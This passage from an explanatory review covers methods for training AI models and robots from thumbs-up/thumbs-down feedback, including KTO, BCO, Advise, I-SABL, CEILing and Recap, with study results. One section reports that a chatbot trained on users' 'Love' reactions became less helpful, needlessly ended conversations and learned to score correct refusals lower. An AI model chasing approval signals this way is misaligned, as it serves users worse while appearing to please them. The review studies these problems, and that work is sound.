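- **z₀** is the reference point, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model overall.
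- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- **β** sets how quickly the curve flattens out. The default is 0.1.
- **λ_D and λ_U** are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers, and λ in the first line is whichever of them applies. It only keeps the loss from going below zero.

With weights of 1, the loss starts at 0.5 because r and z₀ are both 0. Suppose training raises r for a desirable answer to 10, which means making each word of a 200-word answer about 5% more likely. The loss falls to 0.27 if z₀ stays at 0, but returns to 0.5 if z₀ also rises to 10. Indiscriminate changes to the model therefore don't lower the loss, so it has to learn what made that answer desirable.

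Calculating z₀ exactly would require many new answers from the model. KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging r over these mismatched pairs, and replacing any negative average with 0. If a stock phrase has become more likely after every prompt, it increases r for the mismatched answers that contain it, which raises the average.

The slope of the S-curve determines how much each label changes the model. The curve is steepest at the reference point, and its slope falls to less than 3% of that maximum when β(r − z₀) is 5 or −5. Once a desirable answer is very likely, further training on it has little effect. The same happens if a supposedly desirable answer has become very unlikely. Its label may be wrong, but the answer may also be correct and hard to learn, so training with KTO can learn too little from useful examples. Ethayarajh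 and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

In prospect theory, losses also weigh more than equal gains, by a median factor of 2.25 in the original experiments. KTO's default weights for desirable and undesirable answers are both 1, so it doesn't use this part of the theory unless someone changes them. For unbalanced data, the researchers recommend weights that give desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, the desirable weight, λ_D, would be between 10 and 15 if the other weight stayed at 1. The researchers also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge gambles.

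### Early results against pairwise training

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a public set of comparisons. They used the pairs directly for DPO, while for KTO they labelled each preferred answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable. They also tested a version of KTO that used only one answer from each pair.

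| Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |

KTO's largest gains were in mathematics and reasoning, and it did worse on TydiQA. When trained on half the answers, it beat DPO on every benchmark except MMLU. The shape of the loss also mattered. When the researchers replaced the S-curve with a straight line, which gave every label the same weight however much the model had already changed, the BBH score fell from 52.6 to 6.1.

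Human judges also favoured KTO. They compared answers from Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, with reference answers from the dataset. In 214 comparisons for each method, they chose the model's answer 72.9% of the time after KTO training and 62.1% after DPO training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, which did not differ significantly.

These early results come from models that are now small and old. The labels also came from comparisons, so nobody had called the answers good or bad. In a pair of poor answers, the better one would have counted as desirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to work better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions.

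"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" argues that KTO handles contradictory judgements better than DPO. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model is more than 58 times as likely to write B. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy under DPO will still write B more often, whereas a KTO update makes A more likely relative to B. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because DPO also raises A's likelihood relative to B, by a factor of about 58. The proof compares DPO's optimal policy with the direction of a KTO update.

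### Classifying answers as good or bad

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, dispense with prospect theory. Their method, BCO, trains the model as a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down answers. If R is the answer's score (β times r) and δ is a reference point, the losses are

- −log σ(R − δ) for a thumbs-up
- −log σ(δ − R) for a thumbs-down

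The reference point plays the same part as the boundary between "bad" and "good" in the reward model of White and colleagues. Jung and colleagues show that training this classifier also lowers a ceiling on DPO's loss. Let a and b be the scores of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. Then

(1 + e^(δ−a)) × (1 + e^(b−δ)) = 1 + e^(δ−a) + e^(b−δ) + e^(b−a)

The sum of the two classifier losses is always larger than the DPO loss for the pair, log(1 + e^(b−a)). The model can therefore improve on the comparison even if the two answers never appear together in training.

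Surprising labels affect training very differently under BCO and KTO. If a thumbs-up answer scores 5 below the reference point, it has almost no influence under KTO but nearly the greatest possible influence under BCO. A model trained with BCO can therefore learn from difficult examples that have little effect under KTO, but it is also more affected by mistaken labels. Researchers have not settled which behaviour works better. Jung and colleagues found that BCO performed about as well as DPO and KTO on paired data. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss like BCO's, its GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 42.5.

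Later researchers have used KTO and BCO where paired responses are unavailable or unnecessary. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BCO to train a teacher model that reads written feedback on a student model's attempts. Each piece of feedback applies to a single attempt, so no two attempts share the context that a valid comparison needs. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) treats KTO and BCO as the two representative methods, but proposes a correction for individual users because reference points calculated from a batch can introduce bias.

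### Training on real users' reactions

Unpaired labels are attractive mainly because chatbot users already supply them. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model on reactions from users of Meta's chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down but chose the heart-shaped "Love" reaction because it had the strongest positive association with new users still being active in their second week.

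Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a Love reaction. The researchers assembled a million examples, 10% of them with the reaction, and trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get one. The rest counted as negative examples, although most of those users had not reacted at all. In Advise, by contrast, Δ stays the same when the user gives no feedback.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love reactions. Han and colleagues then used the classifier as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter model, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one.

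In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the classifier raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, though this estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 18.7%). A larger weight raised the rate by 28%, or 28 extra reactions per 100,000 messages, but it also lowered the helpfulness score by 16% and led the model to end conversations needlessly. The section on patterned errors discusses this kind of side effect.

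### Two assumptions about the label

Advise and the methods for unpaired answers all assume that a label refers to the behaviour shown. In Advise, Griffith and colleagues apply the label to the action just performed and leave late button presses to future work. KTO and BCO apply it to the answer. But Han and colleagues found that people often use a Love reaction to close a conversation on a friendly note, so it may be weak evidence of how good the last message was. Users also seldom react warmly to a refusal, even when refusing was correct, and their classifier learned to give some proper refusals lower scores.

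*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested learning from reactions that don't refer to the result. Small language models attempted 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. In some runs the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction.

On an online shopping task, one version of this judge treated polite thanks as approval, and three of five models collapsed after learning from failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five models close to those trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of models that judged themselves. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but there were few of them by then.

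In a customer service task, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had changed their booking or account. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Reading the reactions better would not have helped, because the customers didn't know the outcome.

These methods also assume that errors are independent. If three "right" labels at C = 0.8 all repeat a single judgement, the correct probability is 0.8, not the 0.985 that Advise calculates. KTO has no consistency setting, but it also adds up each label's effect separately. It tends to ignore surprising labels, which helps only while they are rare. If thousands of users approve of the same kind of false answer, training makes such answers more likely, and the labels are no longer surprising.

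Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states, which could reveal a teacher who is unreliable only in certain situations. Their method can do this because the learner can check the labels against the game's own reward, whereas a model trained only on users' reactions has nothing to check them against.

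## How people actually use the two buttons

Measuring a teacher's consistency requires knowing which labels are correct. This is simple for a scripted teacher, because the script defines the correct move. It is harder with people, who may approve of several moves in the same position, press nothing, encourage a learner that is doing badly, or stop praising one that has learned the task. None of this means they have misjudged the game, but an algorithm designed for a right-or-wrong label on every move can learn the wrong thing from it.

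### Twenty-six people and a scripted teacher

Cederborg and colleagues expected people's labels to be useful but not as good as a scripted teacher's. After a practice session, their 26 volunteers labelled videos of Pac-Man on two different boards. A scripted teacher then labelled the same moves, using a policy that the researchers had trained with Q-learning until it always won. It marked a move "correct" if the policy would have made it and "bad" if not, and gave no label if the move had not come up during training.

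For each set of labels, a new learner played 1,000 games, using the policy-shaping formula to combine the labels with its own experience. Every learner eventually masters these boards, even without a teacher, so the researchers compared average scores over all 1,000 games. A higher average means the learner improved sooner.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
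| Scripted teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The scripted teacher added 18 points on each board, while people with no instructions about silence added 36 on the first and 59 on the second. The published margins of error are very small because each volunteer's 30 training runs were counted as separate observations. Counting each volunteer once would widen the margins to at most about 6 points on the first board and 23 on the second, and people would still be ahead of the scripted teacher.

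Cederborg and colleagues think the scripted teacher did worse because it knew only one way to win, while a person can approve of several good routes. When they examined its labels, they found that it had marked moves "bad" that belonged to other winning routes. Its labels still helped because they were correct in the most dangerous positions, where only one move escapes the ghost. The scripted teacher also did not label moves it had never seen, so part of the gap could come from the number of labels.

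A person can therefore disagree with one optimal policy without making a mistake. Suppose that two of Pac-Man's four moves lead to a win and two lead to the ghost. The scripted teacher marks one winning move "correct" and the other three moves "bad", while a volunteer marks both winning moves "correct" and the other two "bad". The script has a consistency of 1 and the volunteer 0.75 if the standard is the script's own policy, but the figures are reversed if the standard is whether the move can still win.

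Griffith and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the game's rewards, but researchers usually can't change the task to suit the teacher. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) compared each action with ten near-optimal policies instead of one and averaged the differences. They graded simulated agents this way while 25 people watched or steered them, then tried to predict the grades from the people's brain activity. Averaging reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a good action still gets a poor grade if only one of the ten policies would take it.

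When a task has one obvious right answer, people make few mistakes. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared at 12 points around the edge of the screen. The dog could run to any of the four edges, and only the one the rat came from was correct. About 8.5% of the labels were wrong in two studies with volunteers, and 3.4% in a study with paid online workers. Some people said they had pressed the wrong button or responded too late. Both rates are far below the 30% that Cederborg and colleagues assumed.

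### What silence means

The Pac-Man volunteers gave no label for about 30% of the moves, despite the pause after each one. Cederborg and colleagues tested whether instructions could give this silence a definite meaning. After the first round of labelling, they told 13 volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and asked them to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. They told the other 13 that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better, and asked them to press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Everyone then labelled the same videos again in mirror image, so that the games looked new.

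Telling people that silence meant "good" lowered the scores to about the level of the scripted teacher, while telling them it meant "bad" made little difference. One likely reason for the drop is that the first instruction discouraged people from pressing "correct" for moves that were merely reasonable, so the learner lost that information. With 13 people in each group, the effect of the instructions is less certain than the gap between people and the scripted teacher.

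The researchers also kept the labels fixed and changed how the learner treated silence. Counting silence as approval improved learning on both boards. It worked better even for volunteers who had used silence to mean "bad".

This does not prove that silent people approve. Cederborg and colleagues tried labelling every move in the videos "correct", then tried labelling every move "bad", and the first worked significantly better. Pac-Man won some of the recorded games, whereas random play almost always ends in death, so a learner gains by favouring any move it saw in the videos. Reading silence as approval would have helped for the same reason, even if silence carried no information. The researchers say they would need tasks with different proportions of good and bad moves to settle the question.

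According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), most systems that read brain signals detect only the brain's response to an error and treat the absence of that response as approval or as no feedback.

### Learning a teacher's habits

For many people in the dog-training studies, silence meant the opposite. Loftin and colleagues sorted training sessions by whether people labelled more than half of the correct actions and whether they labelled more than half of the incorrect ones.

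| What the teacher usually labelled | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Online workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect actions | 41% | 86% |
| Correct actions only | 55% | 11% |
| Incorrect actions only | 3% | 1% |
| Neither | 1% | 2% |

The researchers recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups, and many dog trainers reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to teach this way. The online workers are probably closer to the general public, although their figures leave out sessions in which the dog learned less than half of the task.

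Someone who praises correct actions and ignores mistakes is giving information by staying silent. Loftin and colleagues describe a teacher with three numbers. The teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems correct, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after one that seems incorrect. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ if the action is correct
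- εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ if it is incorrect

The researchers used these values for three kinds of scripted teacher, with ε = 0.05. The values in the last column hold if the action was equally likely to be correct or incorrect beforehand.

| Teacher | μ₊ | μ₋ | Probability that the action was correct, after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% |
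| Mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% |

A learner rarely knows in advance which kind of teacher it has. The researchers' algorithm, I-SABL (Inferring Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), works this out during training. If explicit labels have already shown which action is correct in some situations, the learner can check how often the teacher was silent after correct and incorrect actions there. It then uses those habits to interpret silence elsewhere. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

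α × (number of "right" labels − number of "wrong" labels) + β × number of silences

Here α is log((1 − ε)/ε). To find β, the algorithm takes the log of the ratio of the probability of silence after a correct action to that after an incorrect one, and averages it over all possible habits, giving more weight to those that fit the teacher's record. It then updates its estimate of the correct actions and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. For the teacher who mostly praises, α is 2.94 and β would be −1.82 once the habit was known, so each silence would count against an action about 60% as much as an explicit "wrong".

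In the second volunteer study, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence. That study had an unusually high proportion of experienced dog trainers, which suited I-SABL, and only 26 of its 43 participants finished training at least one dog. In a simulated grid with scripted teachers, I-SABL did about as well as the simpler version when the teacher labelled nearly everything. When the teacher mostly praised, I-SABL identified the intended behaviour in an average of 69 steps, compared with 153 for the simpler version.

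Learners did worse when they guessed the teacher's habits wrongly than when they ignored silence. Those that expected criticism but had a teacher who mostly praised failed in most runs, because they took silence after a mistake as approval. The Pac-Man result therefore isn't a safe general rule. Cederborg and colleagues also suggest that the meaning of silence may differ between teachers, and that some teachers' silence may be useless to the learner.

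### More praise than blame

People often give a learner praise it hasn't yet earned. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a virtual robot, to bake a cake. The participants gave feedback by dragging a bar up or down with the mouse, which sent a value between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of each person's feedback was positive. Most people already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against the researchers' first explanation that the feedback was mostly positive because she improved.

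Several participants said they believed Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. The researchers also suggest that people may have felt bad about punishing her, or stopped because punishment seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent often doesn't visibly react to a single label, so a teacher may conclude that it is ignoring criticism.

Encouragement creates false positives when the teacher presses "right" for an action they know was wrong. If the learner adds up its labels, extra praise also makes praise loops more likely. One remedy is a separate button for encouragement, which Thomaz and Breazeal later tried. According to Cederborg and colleagues, this led people to use the feedback signal less for encouragement and improved learning.

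The preference for praise varies between studies. Most of the crowdworkers who judged a robot arm for Yu and colleagues gave a fairly even mix of good and bad labels, but their standards changed over time. When they judged the same 100 clips again, 23 of the 45 people gave noticeably more "good" labels than the first time, 10 gave fewer, and 12 gave about the same number. Because the clips were identical, the change can't be explained by the robot improving.

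A learner's appearance may also affect how positive people's feedback is, but the evidence is weak. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reports a possible trend towards more positive feedback for a "cuter" robot. Loftin and colleagues had people train a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, and found no significant difference in teaching habits between the dog and the robot or between the snake and the arrow. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions relied mainly on praise, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry, but the difference could have been due to chance.

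### Labels for actions that haven't happened yet

Sophie's teachers also used feedback to tell her what to do next. They could click on an object to send a message about it, and the instructions described these messages as feedback. Yet 15 of the 18 people sent messages about the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with these objects that deserved praise, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret positive messages about them as hints to pick them up. For eight people, fewer than half of the messages about objects were about the last object she had used.

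An algorithm that credits each label to the last action credits such a hint to the wrong one. If Sophie has just put down the eggs and the teacher praises the bowl, she learns to put down the eggs. The label counts as an error under the algorithm's definition, even though it may be excellent advice. Allowing for slow reactions, as TAMER does, makes this worse because it credits the label to even earlier actions. Many of Sophie's teachers noticed that messages about objects had no special effect and stopped sending them. Thomaz and colleagues planned to give guidance its own mouse button in the next version.

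Such hints are another sign that people use feedback to communicate, as Ho and colleagues found in three sets of experiments.

### Praise that fades

People may also stop praising a learner once it seems to know what to do. Cederborg and colleagues attribute this finding to Isbell and colleagues (2006), whose program Cobot learned from the users of an online chat room. Stopping praise at that point is a natural way to teach, but it changes the meaning of silence, which may indicate a wrong action early in training and later a right one that no longer needs comment.

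Loftin and colleagues tested a learner that, like Cobot, counts silence as a reward of 0 and averages the rewards for each action. If an action gets five "right" labels and then 15 silences, its average falls from 1 to 0.25. Another action that received a single mistaken "right" still averages 1, so the learner switches to it. A learner that treats silence as criticism can also unlearn a correct action. With the values above for a teacher who mostly praises, 17 silences outweigh ten "right" labels. I-SABL can revise its estimate of the teacher's habits, but it assumes they stayed the same throughout the session. TAMER ignores silence, and COACH leaves the policy unchanged when feedback is zero, so silence doesn't make either of them unlearn a correct action.

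Feedback doesn't always decline over time. Sophie's teachers gave increasingly more feedback per action over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected them to give less. In interviews, the teachers said they had realised their feedback was helping even though Sophie didn't react at once. They could also earn up to $10 depending on how well she baked, which may have helped keep them engaged.

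In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, participants kept the same teaching style in both halves of about 85% of sessions. The most common change, in 7% of sessions, was from mostly praising to labelling both correct and incorrect actions. One participant tolerated early mistakes because the dog was new to the task and punished later ones because it should have known better. Another kept ignoring mistakes but began to praise correct actions only at random. Late in training, silence meant different things from these two teachers, so a rule that interpreted it only by how long the session had lasted would be wrong about at least one of them.

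### What scripted teachers leave out

Researchers often give a scripted teacher just two settings, how often it responds and how often it is correct. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used such a teacher and found that correctness mattered much more than frequency. When the advice was poor, more of it slightly reduced the reward the learner collected.

These two settings determine some of the results in advance. If a scripted teacher labels a random half of all moves, it is as likely to be silent after a good move as after a bad one. Silence then carries no information, so the experiment can't show whether a learner should pay attention to it. To test that, the researcher would have to set separate labeling rates for good and bad moves, as Loftin and colleagues did.

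A scripted teacher can also match an algorithm's assumptions too closely. The teachers in the I-SABL experiments generated feedback with the same formula the learner used to interpret it, and they made errors at the rate the learner assumed. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise gave COACH exact advantages, and Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true consistency. These tests show that an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but tests with people are needed to find out how often they do.

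Tests with scripted teachers don't always overstate how well a method works with people. In Pac-Man, the scripted test understated the value of human labels. In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), a learner advised by one person on about 10% of the possible situations earned a total reward of 9,768, compared with 9,900 for a learner with a scripted adviser that covered all of them and 698 for a learner without advice. This person gave advice instead of right-or-wrong labels, and the researchers varied the uncertainty of the advice artificially, so the comparison is weak evidence about the mistakes people make on their own.

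A more realistic script would approve of every move nearly as good as the best one and sometimes praise effort or change how it gives feedback during training. The researcher would still have to choose how often it did these things. In the same simple game, 55% of sessions with Loftin and colleagues' volunteers relied mainly on praise, compared with 11% of sessions with their online workers, so no single setting would represent both groups.

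## Correcting mistakes in demonstrations

In most of the experiments so far, the learner had no training on the task when the labelling began. Robots usually start with demonstrations instead, which a person records by steering the robot through the task several times. This approach, called *imitation learning*, avoids a long period of random movement, which can be slow and dangerous.

### Three faults

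A robot that learns by imitation may fail because the demonstrator performed badly. Sojib and Begum (2024) recorded demonstrations by people new to robots for *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*. One user pushed a spoon's holder out of place while using a robot arm to pick up the spoon.

A learner can also generalise wrongly from good demonstrations. Suppose a demonstrator turned left to meet one ball and drove straight ahead to meet another. When the learner faces a third ball, it turns left because the situation looks like the first one, and misses the ball.

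The learner may also reach a situation that no demonstration covers. *π*0.6* (2025), an article by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains robot models, describes how this happens. The robot makes a small mistake, such as placing its gripper slightly to one side. The scene now differs a little from anything in the recordings, so the next mistake is likely to be bigger, and the errors compound until the robot fails. Skilled demonstrators don't prevent this, because they rarely make mistakes and so rarely show how to recover from them. If each action had a 1% chance of taking the robot permanently outside the situations in the recordings, only 37% of attempts would still be within them after 100 actions, or five seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second.

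Right-or-wrong feedback can correct a bad demonstration or a wrong generalisation if the learner has a better example to use. For instance, if one user pushed the holder away and another picked up the spoon cleanly, marking the first action "wrong" leaves the learner with the second. In a situation that no demonstration covers, "wrong" shows only that the learner's guess failed. Every stored example may be equally unsuitable, so the right action has to come from a person or from the learner's own attempts.

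### Moving a bad example further away

Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007), in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*, tested right-or-wrong feedback on a simulated robot that had to intercept a moving ball. The learner stored each moment of the demonstrations as a situation paired with the demonstrator's action. To choose an action, it found the stored situation nearest to the current one and copied its paired action.

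After a practice run, the teacher flagged the stretches that had gone badly. The learner had kept a record of which example it copied at each moment, so it could trace every flag back to an example. Each example has a scaling factor m, which starts at 1 and multiplies the example's distance from the current situation. A flag changes the factor to

m ← m + κ / d

Here d is the distance between the example and the situation in which the robot copied it, and κ is a small positive constant. A larger m makes the example count as further away, so the robot is less likely to copy it again.

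Suppose κ is 0.1. An example of turning left is 0.40 away and an example of driving straight is 0.48 away, so the robot turns left. When the teacher flags the turn, the factor for turning left rises to 1 + 0.1/0.40 = 1.25. This puts the left-turn example at a scaled distance of 0.50, so next time the robot drives straight. But in a situation 0.10 from the left-turn example, the scaled distance is 0.125, and the robot will still turn left unless another example is almost as close.

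Dividing by d protects examples that the robot copied only because it had nothing closer. A flag for an example five units away would raise its factor by only 0.02. The mistake in that case comes from a gap in the demonstrations, and the example may be good for situations closer to its own.

On the test set, the learner intercepted the ball 56% of the time before the critique and 70% afterwards, compared with 62% for the demonstrator. The average run shortened from 2.73 to 1.96 seconds. The learner began below the demonstrator's level, so some of its failures came from poor copying or from gaps in the demonstrations. Better copying alone would have raised its success rate only to about 62%, which suggests that the flags also removed some of the demonstrator's bad choices.

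The teacher didn't need to know what caused a mistake, because the same flag worked for a bad demonstration and for a good one used in the wrong place. Argall and colleagues consider this an advantage because people are generally better at judging a performance than an algorithm.

The demonstrator, however, was a program the researchers had written by hand, and the whole experiment was simulated. One label could also undo another. If driving straight also turns out badly and the teacher flags it, its scaled distance rises from 0.48 to 0.58, and the robot goes back to turning left, which the teacher has already rejected. Flags also could not fill gaps in the demonstrations, because the robot could only choose among actions the demonstrator had taken.

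### When "wrong" leaves nothing better

After a "wrong", a learner with four possible moves in Pac-Man has only three others to consider, but one controlling a steering wheel or a robot arm has a great many. Suppose an engineer divides a steering wheel's range into 100 angles, all equally likely to be right. Naming the right angle gives the learner 6.6 bits of information, while a "wrong" that rules out ten angles gives 0.15 bits.

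Argall, Browning and Veloso (*Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, 2009) therefore tested corrections as well as verdicts. In their Binary Critiquing method, the teacher flags poor stretches of the learner's performance, as in the 2007 experiment. In Advice-Operator Policy Improvement, the teacher also corrects each poor stretch, using continuous values suitable for motion commands. One test task was simulated and the other used a Segway, a self-balancing wheeled platform. With flags, the learner became more successful and efficient than the demonstrator. With corrections, it did about as well as, or better than, a learner given more demonstrations instead. These comparisons use different baselines, so they don't establish which kind of feedback works better.

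A "wrong" label is also hard to use with a neural network that learns by imitation. Training such a network reduces the squared difference between its predicted action and the recorded one. An engineer could give a bad action a weight of −1, so that training moves the prediction away from it. But the squared difference has no upper limit, so the prediction would keep moving. Beck (2020), in *Human-Actor Human-Critic*, a master's thesis on teaching cars to steer, expects training to diverge for this reason. A weight of 0 avoids this problem but discards the action, which Beck calls wasteful. Beck adds that an onlooker finds it hard to supply the right action without taking over the controls.

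Beck's compromise is to ask how wrong an action was. One person drives, straying off course on purpose so that the data include awkward situations, and a second person judges the size of each error. Suppose the driver steers 10 degrees to the right, and the critic puts the error at 4 degrees without giving a direction. The right angle is then about 6 or about 14 degrees. Beck's "margin" method allows for some inaccuracy in the critic. With an allowance of 25%, the learner pays no penalty for angles 3 to 5 degrees on either side of the driver's, and a growing penalty outside those two ranges. The learner has to use similar situations elsewhere in the data to work out which range is right. If the critic also gives a direction, the feedback amounts to a correction.

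The margin methods worked best in Beck's tests on artificial data, where the right action followed a simple curve and the recorded actions were random. Beck also began collecting real steering data but reports difficulty learning from it, so the idea remains largely untested on cars.

### Correct it or discard it

A teacher can often see how to fix a small error but not how to rescue a robot that has got into a tangle. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, let the teacher decide which case applies. Their system, CEILing (Corrective and Evaluative Interactive Learning), trains on ten demonstrations first. The robot then practises under the teacher's eye, choosing an action 20 times a second, and stores each action with a weight q:

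- q = 1 as long as the teacher does nothing.
- q = 0 once the teacher marks the behaviour as bad, until the teacher switches it back.
- q = α when the teacher adjusts the movement with a remote controller. The learner then stores the adjusted action.

Training reduces the loss

loss = −q × log π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, as before. A weight of 1 makes the stored action more likely, and a weight of 0 removes it from training. The value of α is the number of uncorrected actions divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher corrects a fifth of the actions, α is 4, so the corrections together count as much as all the other actions would at full weight.

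Ten people trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks. The researchers compared CEILing with methods that each left out part of the feedback. For every method that involved a teacher, they ran each task three times with different people, then tested each resulting policy in 100 attempts. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Training after the first ten demonstrations | Close a microwave | Push a button | Lift a lid off a pan | Unplug a charger |
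|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 25 | 28 | 20 |
| Good-or-bad labels only | 81 | 41 | 42 | 32 |
| Corrections only, discarding everything else | 71 | 75 | 76 | 73 |
| Corrections, keeping everything else | 89 | 91 | 85 | 83 |
| Corrections and labels (CEILing) | 92 | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| 90 more demonstrations | 88 | 80 | 56 | 74 |

Labels alone raised the success rate by 3 to 16 points compared with training on only the ten demonstrations. Corrections helped far more on three of the four tasks. Chisari and colleagues suspect that people pressed the button slightly too early or too late, which left some bad actions in the training data. A robot that succeeds only a fifth of the time also produces little behaviour worth keeping, so labelling its actions can't help much.

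The rows for CEILing and for the method that corrects but keeps everything else show what a verdict adds to corrections. The option to mark behaviour as bad added 3 points on the microwave and button tasks, 11 on the lid task and 12 on the charger task. Each figure comes from three runs, so the 3-point differences could easily be chance. All ten participants said the option was useful because it covered cases they could not correct effectively.

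Chisari and colleagues also gave two standard reinforcement learning algorithms a sparse reward for completing each task, and neither solved the tasks. On a real robot arm, CEILing reached success rates between 83% and 95% on four other tasks. Each task took at most 61 minutes of training, including scene resets, and the teacher corrected between 16% and 24% of the robot's steps.

### From one label per attempt to one per action

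Chisari and colleagues trained a small network from scratch for each task. Many robots now use a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers still adapt such a model to a particular robot mainly by imitation, but reinforcement learning from the robot's own experience has recently become practical at scale.

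The survey's example is Recap, a method from Physical Intelligence. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) used it to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The model first learns from demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task repeatedly, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes control to correct the robot's mistakes.

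A fixed formula turns each label into rewards:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step of a successful attempt
- −C for the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large number

C has to be large because the formula also penalizes each step. If C were 300, a robot that failed after 100 steps would lose about 400 points, while one that succeeded after 500 steps would lose about 500. No step earns a positive reward, so this formula does not create praise loops.

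Recap has a hand-built reward function, but it is the same for every task. People decide what counts as a properly folded shirt by labelling attempts, so nobody has to define it in code.

Labelling whole attempts brings back the credit assignment problem. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up a portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot fails much later, when it can't fit the basket into the machine. To trace the failure to the grasp, Recap trains a second network, the *value function*, to predict the rewards still to come from the camera images and the instruction. For an attempt that is going well, this prediction is minus the number of steps still needed. The advantage of an action is then

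A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after those steps) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 400 steps, so V(now) is −400. If it predicts 320 fifty steps later, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot has made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If the later prediction is 380 instead, the advantage is −30, because the robot spent 50 steps on 20 steps' worth of progress. After a bad grasp, the predicted number of steps should rise immediately, long before the robot reaches the machine.

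Recap then labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and negative otherwise. The model trains on every action with this label added to its input as a line of text, so it learns which actions go with each label. During deployment, the system always supplies the positive label. The model therefore still learns from actions labeled negative, whereas a weight of 0 in CEILing removes an action from training, and the negative label doesn't push the model away from an action without limit.

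When an operator takes over from the robot, the operator's actions always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always give good corrections. But they concede that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts don't do it equally well every time, and that corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found by itself.

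### What the robots gained

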